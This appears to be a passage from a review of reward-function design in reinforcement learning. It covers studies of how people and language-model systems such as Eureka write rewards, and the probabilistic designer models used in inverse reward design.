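| Term | Unaided participant | Aided participant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
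| Legs touching the ground | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.68** | **0.62** |
| **Landings on the pad** | **0%** | **100%** |

The rewards look almost the same, and the useless one has the higher coefficient. The engine penalties are the most likely cause of the failure. Running both engines for a hundred steps subtracts 20 points, the whole difference between a crash and a safe landing. The penalties may also have raised the coefficient, because the expert preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first, and agreement about bad runs counted as much as agreement about good ones.

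Three of the 11 participants gave an important term the wrong sign. One reward function gave 20 points for crashing, and two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. None of the three led to a landing on the pad. One of these participants had the coefficient and stopped at a score of 0.42, so a low score is not always enough for people to find the mistake.

Lunar Lander's standard reward uses the same eight terms and succeeded every time, so the terms were adequate. The researchers also had a computer choose the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient and the expert's judgments on 148 pairs. Over ten attempts, the learned weights averaged 70%, about as good as the aided participants' weights. For tasks like this one, it may make more sense to ask people for comparisons and have a computer choose the weights.

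### One reward for each environment

Designers usually want one reward that works in many environments, but a change that fixes the reward in one environment can break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment. They then combined the rewards by Bayesian inference, treating each as evidence about a single underlying goal.

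The two main studies recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, 30 people tuned rewards for routes through five grids with different types of terrain. In the other, another 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods.

Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In environments that participants had not seen, regret (how far the robot fell short of the best possible behaviour) was 69.8% lower. Some of this gain could have come from the inference, so the researchers also applied it to the single rewards. This improved their results, but separate rewards still did better.

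Participants saw the route or movement they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. They had difficulty finding numbers that produced that behaviour in several places at once. Participant P23 had a similar problem on the food-and-water grid, with a reward that worked only at short distances.

Follow-up studies support this explanation. Separate rewards helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the task was easy with either method, and with all five, each grid was about as hard as the whole problem. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five grids, but not with three, seven or nine, although the quality advantage remained. But the participants were not reinforcement learning practitioners, who may find it easier to tune one reward for several environments.

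### From objectives to weights

In all these studies the researchers supplied the terms of the reward, so the studies could not show how often people choose the wrong terms. The framework that Shi and Knox published in August 2026 covers the earlier stage of choosing them. The designer first lists measurable stand-ins for the fundamental objectives. An algorithm then uses a map of which quantities cause which to pick the cheapest set of stand-ins that covers every objective. This is meant to prevent a reward from counting the same outcome twice.

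The designer then sets the weights by answering questions about invented runs. Suppose the terms are trip time and cost, and the designer prefers a trip that is 10 minutes shorter but costs $5 more. A minute must then be worth at least 50 cents, so the method discards all weights that value it at less. The next question cuts the remaining range roughly in half. For a given precision, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, or slightly faster.

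Each question concerns a trade-off that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict each other. This means the method cannot detect a mistaken answer, which may permanently rule out the right weights. The algorithm may also replace an outcome with its causes when those are easier to measure. For example, it may replace collisions with following distance, which would put hints back into the reward. Shi and Knox present only the theory, so it is unknown whether people can use the method.

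### The loop in Eureka

Since 2023, researchers have built many systems in which a language model does the writing. *Eureka*, one of the first, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
3. The system trains an agent on each one that runs, and scores the agents on the task metric.
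4. It keeps the best reward and summarises how each term's value changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 rewards for each task. Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four. Eureka's rewards beat the rewards written by the tasks' human designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison favoured the human rewards in one respect, because engineers had tuned the learner's settings for them. But Eureka could select from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison. The result shows that the whole system finds rewards that score better, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than an expert at writing a single reward.

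*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides some evidence on how much the revisions matter. In its experiments, Eureka's method was allowed 80 reward functions for each of ten robot-arm tasks. Writing all 80 at once, with no feedback, did about as well as spreading them unevenly over five rounds, with average success differing by at most two percentage points. On the three hardest tasks, spreading them out raised success by two to six points. Much of the method's advantage over a person may therefore come from the number of drafts.

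### Comparing the automated methods

Later systems changed the loop. In *RF-Agent*, for example, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) arranged the rewards in a tree and had the model change a reward's structure, adjust its weights, or borrow parts from other rewards. They reported better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) found smaller differences. It tested six published methods, including Eureka and RF-Agent, on up to 21 tasks, using the same language model and learning algorithm for every method within each benchmark. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best overall, and no other method was consistently ahead. This suggests that the advantage Gao and colleagues reported does not carry over everywhere, but it doesn't refute their result, since they used other tasks and models.

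The researchers also switched on 30 design choices one at a time. Four clearly helped:

- testing the agent from the point in training where its return was highest
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- scoring rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Reward-writing tips, the simulator's source code and feedback on each reward term had no clear benefit on average, though Eureka's designers had counted the last two among its key ingredients. With 30 comparisons, one of the four successes could be due to chance. Still, after trying 24 configurations, the researchers found a combination of simple choices that outranked all six published methods when it used the benchmark's own reward to select candidates.

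Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most rewards were weighted sums, and the model mainly adjusted the weights instead of changing the terms. They also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. A distance of 0 means that both have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On the robot-arm tasks, most methods started at about 0.2 and moved slightly further away. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

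The growing distance from the benchmark's reward suggests that the revisions improved the trained agents without bringing the reward closer to a common description of the task. It does not prove that the rewards got worse, because the benchmark's reward is also an imperfect statement of the goal. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards in this comparison, and other models might behave differently.

### When a detailed description is not enough

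*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) tested whether language models write poor rewards because people describe tasks too vaguely. Gemini 3 wrote rewards for setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to diabetes patients and controlling traffic. Each task had two hidden target rewards. The model received either no description of the objective, one that a careful person might write, or a very detailed one written by a model that had seen the target. The study compared each result with the target using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

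A very detailed description often did not help. For one insulin target, the average coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. Each figure averages only three attempts, so the differences mean little, but all three coefficients are poor. The description helped when the target was simple. For a traffic target that was the average speed of all vehicles, the coefficient rose from 0.67 to 1.00.

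The detailed descriptions sometimes gave exact exchange rates. The description of the harder pandemic target specified how many critical cases were as bad as a given level of restrictions, but the model's rewards were poorly aligned even so. The insulin description was incomplete, because it mentioned a "non-linear transformation" of blood sugar without giving the formula.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results by asking the model for comparisons. In their method, EARS, two language models discuss the task and agree on a few measurable terms. Each question is then to pick the better of two made-up runs, shown only as totals for each term. A standard fitting procedure turns the answers into weights. When a language model answered the questions from the same descriptions, EARS did better in nearly every case. For the insulin target above, it scored 0.85 with the realistic description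 and 0.84 with the detailed one. It did worse on one traffic target with the realistic description.

The model therefore had much of the information it needed but failed to turn it into a good reward. Comparing totals may be easier for the model than choosing numbers that an agent will collect at every step, as it seems to be for people. But EARS also changed how the model chose the terms and used many more model calls, so the study does not isolate the effect of the comparisons. No human has yet tried to judge these invented runs, some of which could not happen.

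### Which human faults carry over

Booth and colleagues' participants had the exact task metric, but knowing the goal was not enough for them or for Gemini 3. Models can also make errors much like the lander participants' wrong signs. *Eureka* includes a reward function for rotating an object that contains an "angular velocity penalty". In the code, the penalty is 0.2 when the object spins just above a threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. An agent can therefore reduce the penalty by spinning the object faster, which is presumably the opposite of what the name was meant to convey. Selecting rewards by score does not favor correcting such a term if the trained agent does well anyway.

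Automated search also tunes a reward on one learner, as people do. Eureka trained every candidate with the same algorithm and kept the reward that scored best, which is how people come to overfit. Language models also mix hints with the goal, usually in one weighted sum. Eureka makes the model list each term separately, so a reader can see the parts, but nothing marks which ones the designer cares about.

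A person may lose patience and settle for the fourth attempt at a reward function, but a program that uses a language model can train 40 agents, record every result and discard code that doesn't run. It can also test rewards on several algorithms and environments with little human effort, which would address two of the main faults in hand-written rewards. It is unknown whether language models also rank conditions by how good they seem, as 83% of the experts did. Having them fill in the four numbers for the food-and-water grid would be an easy way to find out.

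People still supply the metric or the description, and a faster search makes mistakes in either more harmful. Some systems replace the metric with a model that evaluates video of the agent, but such a model can miss what people miss, such as how hard a robot presses. In the October 2026 study, one of these models scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people found the problem only when they looked at the clips.

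## What the findings mean for models of the designer

Some methods treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as an exact statement of it. These methods need a designer model, which is a formal assumption about how likely a designer with particular goals is to write a particular reward. Researchers can now compare these assumptions with observations of designers at work.

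### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known model of the designer. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, and her reward leaves out lava. A robot that optimizes this reward as written may later drive through lava. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests, so the robot should treat both rewards as equally likely to be what she meant.

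In the formal version, w* is the true reward, w̃ the reward the designer wrote and M the training environment. U(w̃, w*) is the true reward that an agent following w̃ earns on average in M. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M) = exp(β × U(w̃, w*)) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β × U) over every reward the designer could have written, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 every reward is equally likely. At β = 0.1, a reward whose behaviour is worth 10 more true points is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

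P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

P(w*) is the probability of w* before anyone sees w̃. One of the paper's approximations treats w̃ as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces. Alice's training environment has no lava, so her reward provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains uncertain about it. The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and avoids the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

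In their simulations, robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The researchers drew the rewards at random or set them by hand instead of asking people to design them. Later studies, including Ratner and colleagues', applied the same model to rewards that people wrote, but measured how well the resulting robots behaved, not whether the model describes how people write rewards.

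### One reward in two layouts

Participant P23's reward for the food-and-water grid, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], shows how the model works on a real case. Suppose the two possible goals, avoiding hunger (the actual task) and avoiding thirst, are equally likely at first. The table gives approximate scores for a 200-step run.

| Food and water | Agent's behaviour | Steps without hunger | Steps without thirst |
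|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners | Travels between them | 106 | 146 |
| Adjacent corners | Only drinks | 0 | 182 |
| Opposite corners | Travels between them | 45 | 117 |
| Opposite corners | Only drinks | 0 | 182 |

To simplify the calculation, suppose also that β is 0.02 and that the designer could have written only two rewards, one for each behaviour. In adjacent corners, P23's reward makes the agent travel. A designer who cared about hunger would write that reward with probability 0.89, and one who cared about thirst would write it with probability 0.33. The probability that P23 cared about hunger is therefore 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.33) = 0.73.

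When the food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy under the same reward is to stay at the water. The two probabilities are now 0.29 and 0.79, so the inference gives a 73% chance that P23 cared about thirst, which is wrong.

The model therefore works only if the reward produced the behaviour its designer wanted in the environment used for the inference. Whoever uses the model also has to know which environments the designer tested. P23, for example, may never have tried opposite corners.

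### Checking the premises

The formula combines several premises, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

One premise of these models is that designers choose a reward by the behaviour it produces. The survey by Booth and colleagues fits this fairly well, since most practitioners had watched the trained agent. But most experts in the grid task also ranked conditions by how good they seemed, which doesn't require thinking about behaviour. They might have corrected the numbers after watching the agent, but they tried only about four rewards each.

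Designers can also select only for behaviour they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a simulated humanoid had done its task correlated only 0.26 with the benchmark's score. A designer who judges by eye will favour rewards whose results look right, so U should measure apparent rather than true success.

The calculations also assume that the agent plans almost perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their method for any kind of agent, but in practice they use one that picks each run with a probability that rises exponentially with its return. Ratner and colleagues assume a perfect planner. Designers in the studies watched learning algorithms, which often fall well short of the best policy. For example, cars trained on the older of the two CARLA rewards drove at one batch size and mostly stood still at another. A calculation that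 assumes a planner cannot show which behavior the reward's designer saw.

The near-optimal agent also responds unrealistically to the scale of a reward. If two runs differ in return by 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises this to more than 99.99%. The model therefore predicts that designers will prefer large rewards, although these can ruin training with real algorithms.

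Another premise is that designers are more likely to write better rewards than worse ones. Experts probably are, to some degree, since most wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts, though fewer than half did in the hard ones. Measuring how much better than chance they did requires knowing what share of all possible rewards would have worked. Booth and colleagues do not report that share, so their published results cannot be used to estimate β. Running value iteration on a large sample of rewards would provide it.

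The formula also requires a list of the rewards the designer could have written, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes is known. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when such a list is wrong. Suppose a shopper picks a flashy package over a cheaper one that they had no way to judge on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Likewise, a designer who considered four rewards may have picked the best of them without thinking of a better one.

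Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their model implicitly treats errors as independent. Independent errors would tend to cancel out across several designers, but errors from a shared habit would not. Participants P20, P23 and P25, for example, all scored being free of thirst at least as highly as being free of hunger.

The method is designed for errors that appear only in new environments, but on the grid, five of the 30 rewards already failed in the easy layouts. The driving audit is more favourable to the method. Most of the audited rewards score a crash above a parked car, but all of them score a safe arrival highest. A near-optimal agent would therefore usually arrive safely, and the size of the crash penalty would hardly affect U. The inference would leave uncertain how bad the designer considers a crash, instead of treating the tiny penalty as accurate.

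*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, assumes that once the true reward is given, the written reward does not depend on the environment. This may be true of a first draft by someone who ranks conditions, because such a ranking does not depend on how far apart the food and water are. It is not true of later drafts by a designer who watches an agent and edits the reward in response.

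### What Booth and colleagues' findings support

Booth and colleagues say their results support inverse reward design, which treats a reward function as an observation about the designer's intent. They cite as evidence the rewards that worked only in some layouts. They also write that designers commonly behave as the approach assumes, "designing reward functions as observations and not as true problem specifications."

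If about half of experts write a reward that fails somewhere in a small grid, it is unsafe for an agent to assume that the numbers it receives define the task. But this finding is compatible with any designer model that allows mistakes, including one in which designers pick rewards at random. The results do not show that the probability of a reward rises exponentially with U, or that a near-perfect planner is the right way to calculate U.

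Participants also probably didn't mean their rewards as observations. They were trying to train the best agent they could, and many chose numbers to help the algorithm learn. Booth and colleagues suggest studying designers' systematic errors and building a better inference method on top of inverse reward design. That would be unnecessary if the existing formula already described designers well.

### Whether a bonus for drinking reveals a goal

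Suppose a designer gives an agent extra reward for not being thirsty. They may value this for its own sake, or they may only be trying to lead the agent to food. Start from even odds, and suppose that a designer who values it always adds the bonus, while one who does not adds it with probability q, as a hint. Once we see the bonus, the probability that the designer values quenched thirst is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

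| Chance that other designers add the hint (q) | Probability that this designer values quenched thirst |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 97% | 0.51 |

The bonus is strong evidence of a goal if hints are rare, but almost no evidence if nearly everyone adds them. These figures are only illustrative. The 97% is the share of experts on the grid who shaped their reward in any way, not the share who added this bonus, and the other two values of q are invented.

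A wrong value of q causes larger errors as evidence accumulates. Suppose three designers with the same goal each add the bonus. Assuming q = 10% gives a probability of 0.999 that they value quenched thirst, but if q is actually 97%, the correct probability is 0.52.

Inverse reward design avoids part of this problem because it depends on behaviour, not on the separate terms of the reward. Potential-based shaping, used correctly, does not change how runs from the same start compare, so it does not affect the inference. The main difficulty is hints that change the best policy, because the formula treats the changed behaviour as something the designer wanted.

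### Changes to the model

The evidence suggests four changes. The simplest to state is to calculate U from the learning algorithm the designer used. Researchers who search for good rewards already define their problem this way. For example, *RDA* (2026), which describes an automated reward designer, scores a reward by the policy that a given learning algorithm produces from it. No published method seems to do the same when inferring intent. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* calls it intractable to run reinforcement learning naively inside the inference.

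On a small task, this should be feasible because each candidate reward needs only one set of training runs, which researchers can score under every possible goal. Training ten DDQN agents for each of the 107 rewards in Booth and colleagues' comparison of algorithms would take about 54 hours on one machine, at three minutes per agent. A walking robot or a language model would need far more computing time.

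A second change is to allow for designers who rank states by how good they seem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, provide a possible formula. Apart from scale and a constant, the written reward is a mixture of the true reward r and the long-run value V of each state:

w̃ = (1 − λ)r + λV

A designer with λ = 0 writes down the goal, and one with λ = 1 writes down how promising each state is. Even a small λ can do great damage. In one example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, collects a large reward M at the goal and returns to the common state. It can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

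If M is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, the intended cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Under the mixed reward, staying on the stepping stone becomes the best policy once λ exceeds about 0.06. The agent then loses one point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result. Quenched thirst on the food-and-water grid is a similar stepping stone, since an agent can keep returning to it without ever eating.

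Marklund and colleagues mostly study rewards learned from people's choices, and they warn that their exact formula is probably too restrictive for real settings. Nobody seems to have fitted it to handwritten rewards. They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can recover V instead of r when people compare single moves and consider future prospects. So asking designers for comparisons instead of numbers doesn't automatically solve the problem.

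A third change is to model shaping terms separately from the goal. If designers wrote one reward to express the goal and another to train the agent, as Booth and colleagues recommend, an inference method could treat the first as a statement of intent and the second as a choice made to suit the learner. For older rewards that don't separate the two, it could estimate the probability that each term is there for shaping, as in the drinking example. We found no existing method that does this for written rewards.

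The fourth change is to use the history of revisions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* does this in part. Its system proposes a new environment, the designer revises the reward to work there too, and the system treats each revision as further evidence about the true reward. In the study with 14 robotics experts, this method led to fewer violations than choosing difficult or random environments.

The calculation assumes, however, that each reward is independent of the earlier ones. In practice, designers often write a new draft by editing an old one. If one reward favours an interpretation by 3 to 1, treating four nearly identical drafts as independent would raise the odds to 81 to 1, although the designer may have added almost no information after the first. The same problem arises when language models write the rewards, because their later revisions mostly adjust the reward's weights.

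We may learn more from a designer's edits than from the drafts. When P5 realised that a penalty was too large because it would continue all the way back to the water, the reason for the edit revealed something about the intended behaviour. But in the survey, practitioners more often changed a reward to get past a learning plateau than to close a loophole. A model of revisions would need to include what the designer saw before each edit and, ideally, why they made it. No inference method seems to use this information.

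### Designers with wrong beliefs about the environment

A designer can reason correctly and still write a bad reward because they misunderstand the environment. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the designer has mixed them up. Any reward the designer would accept as correct makes the agent press the wrong switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works both in the environment the designer imagines and in the real one.

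This example challenges inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that explains the designer's choice and applies elsewhere. But the example depends on a limit on what the designer can reward. The agent cannot act after reaching an end state, and rewards in the formal set-up depend on the current state and action, so the designer can reward only pressing a switch. If they could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever way the switches were wired. This is a good argument for the textbook rule of rewarding what one wants achieved.

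Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring which states the designer expects the agent to visit or avoid. Their method looks for states that every optimal policy visits, or that none visits, in the environment as the designer imagines it. It then searches for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the real environment. If there is none, the designer answers questions about particular states. On small grids of up to 12 × 12 cells, the method used an average of about 1 to 14 questions and took less than four minutes.

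In one study, inverse reward design usually violated at least one expectation, but this was a modified version that skipped the inference over possible rewards. The study's own method never violated an expectation, but it received the designer's beliefs in advance, and the answers to its questions came from the correct solution. With real designers, somebody would have to find out those beliefs first.

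Methods that learn from choices can also infer the wrong reward when the person choosing misunderstands the environment. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person wrongly believes that an agent leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right. The inferred reward then favours moving left at the edge, although the agent would stay where it is and lose reward.

Wrong beliefs about the task probably explain few of the errors on the food-and-water grid, because the researchers had explained the rules to participants. Participants had more trouble working out what followed from those rules. Wrong beliefs may matter more in driving research, where one first author did not know how long a time step lasted.

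### Whether a detailed model would do better

Some research on learning from behaviour suggests that a more realistic model of the designer could help. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a path to a small reward because they do not see the larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person chose almost rationally infers that the two rewards are similar in size.

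But the detailed model has to be right, and there is little evidence for one. The 83% of experts who ranked conditions were 25 of 30 people, all tested on one grid, so the true share among similar experts could plausibly be from 66% to 93%. Those experts also used six strategies and often switched between them. A model with separate settings for ranking, hints, learning algorithms and revisions could fit these 30 people closely but predict other experts poorly.

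Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a case in which a richer model did worse than a simple one. Their 60 participants moved through a grid whose three tile colours could each be safe or dangerous. Some were trying only to score points, while others also wanted to teach an observer which colours were safe. The simple model assumed that everyone was trying only to score points, and the richer one assumed that everyone was teaching.

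The simple model inferred the rewards slightly better than the richer model even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. When people were not teaching, the richer model was much worse. Milli and Dragan tried estimating how strongly each person was teaching, but this did not help. They point out that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring what those people want.

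In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. This worst case requires the model to be wrong at exactly the actions in the data. But under an additional assumption about how smoothly behaviour changes with the reward, they show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. They studied demonstrations, and whether their assumption holds for written rewards is unknown.

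The crude designer model has also been useful. Ratner and colleagues used it alone to improve rewards that people had written for several environments at once. A sensible next step may be to keep the basic formula and add uncertainty about a few common faults, such as hints, instead of building a detailed account of how designers think. Someone who considers every value of q between 0 and 100% equally likely would give the drinking bonus a probability of 0.67 of being a goal. This is more cautious than the 0.91 that follows from assuming hints are rare, and it leaves good reason to ask the designer.

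Booth and colleagues' data cannot show which model infers intent best, because all 30 participants had the same goal. A model that always output "avoid hunger" would get a perfect score. In a better test, researchers would tell some designers to minimise hunger and others to minimise both hunger and thirst. They could then apply each designer model to the written rewards, without giving it the goals, and count how often it infers the right goal.
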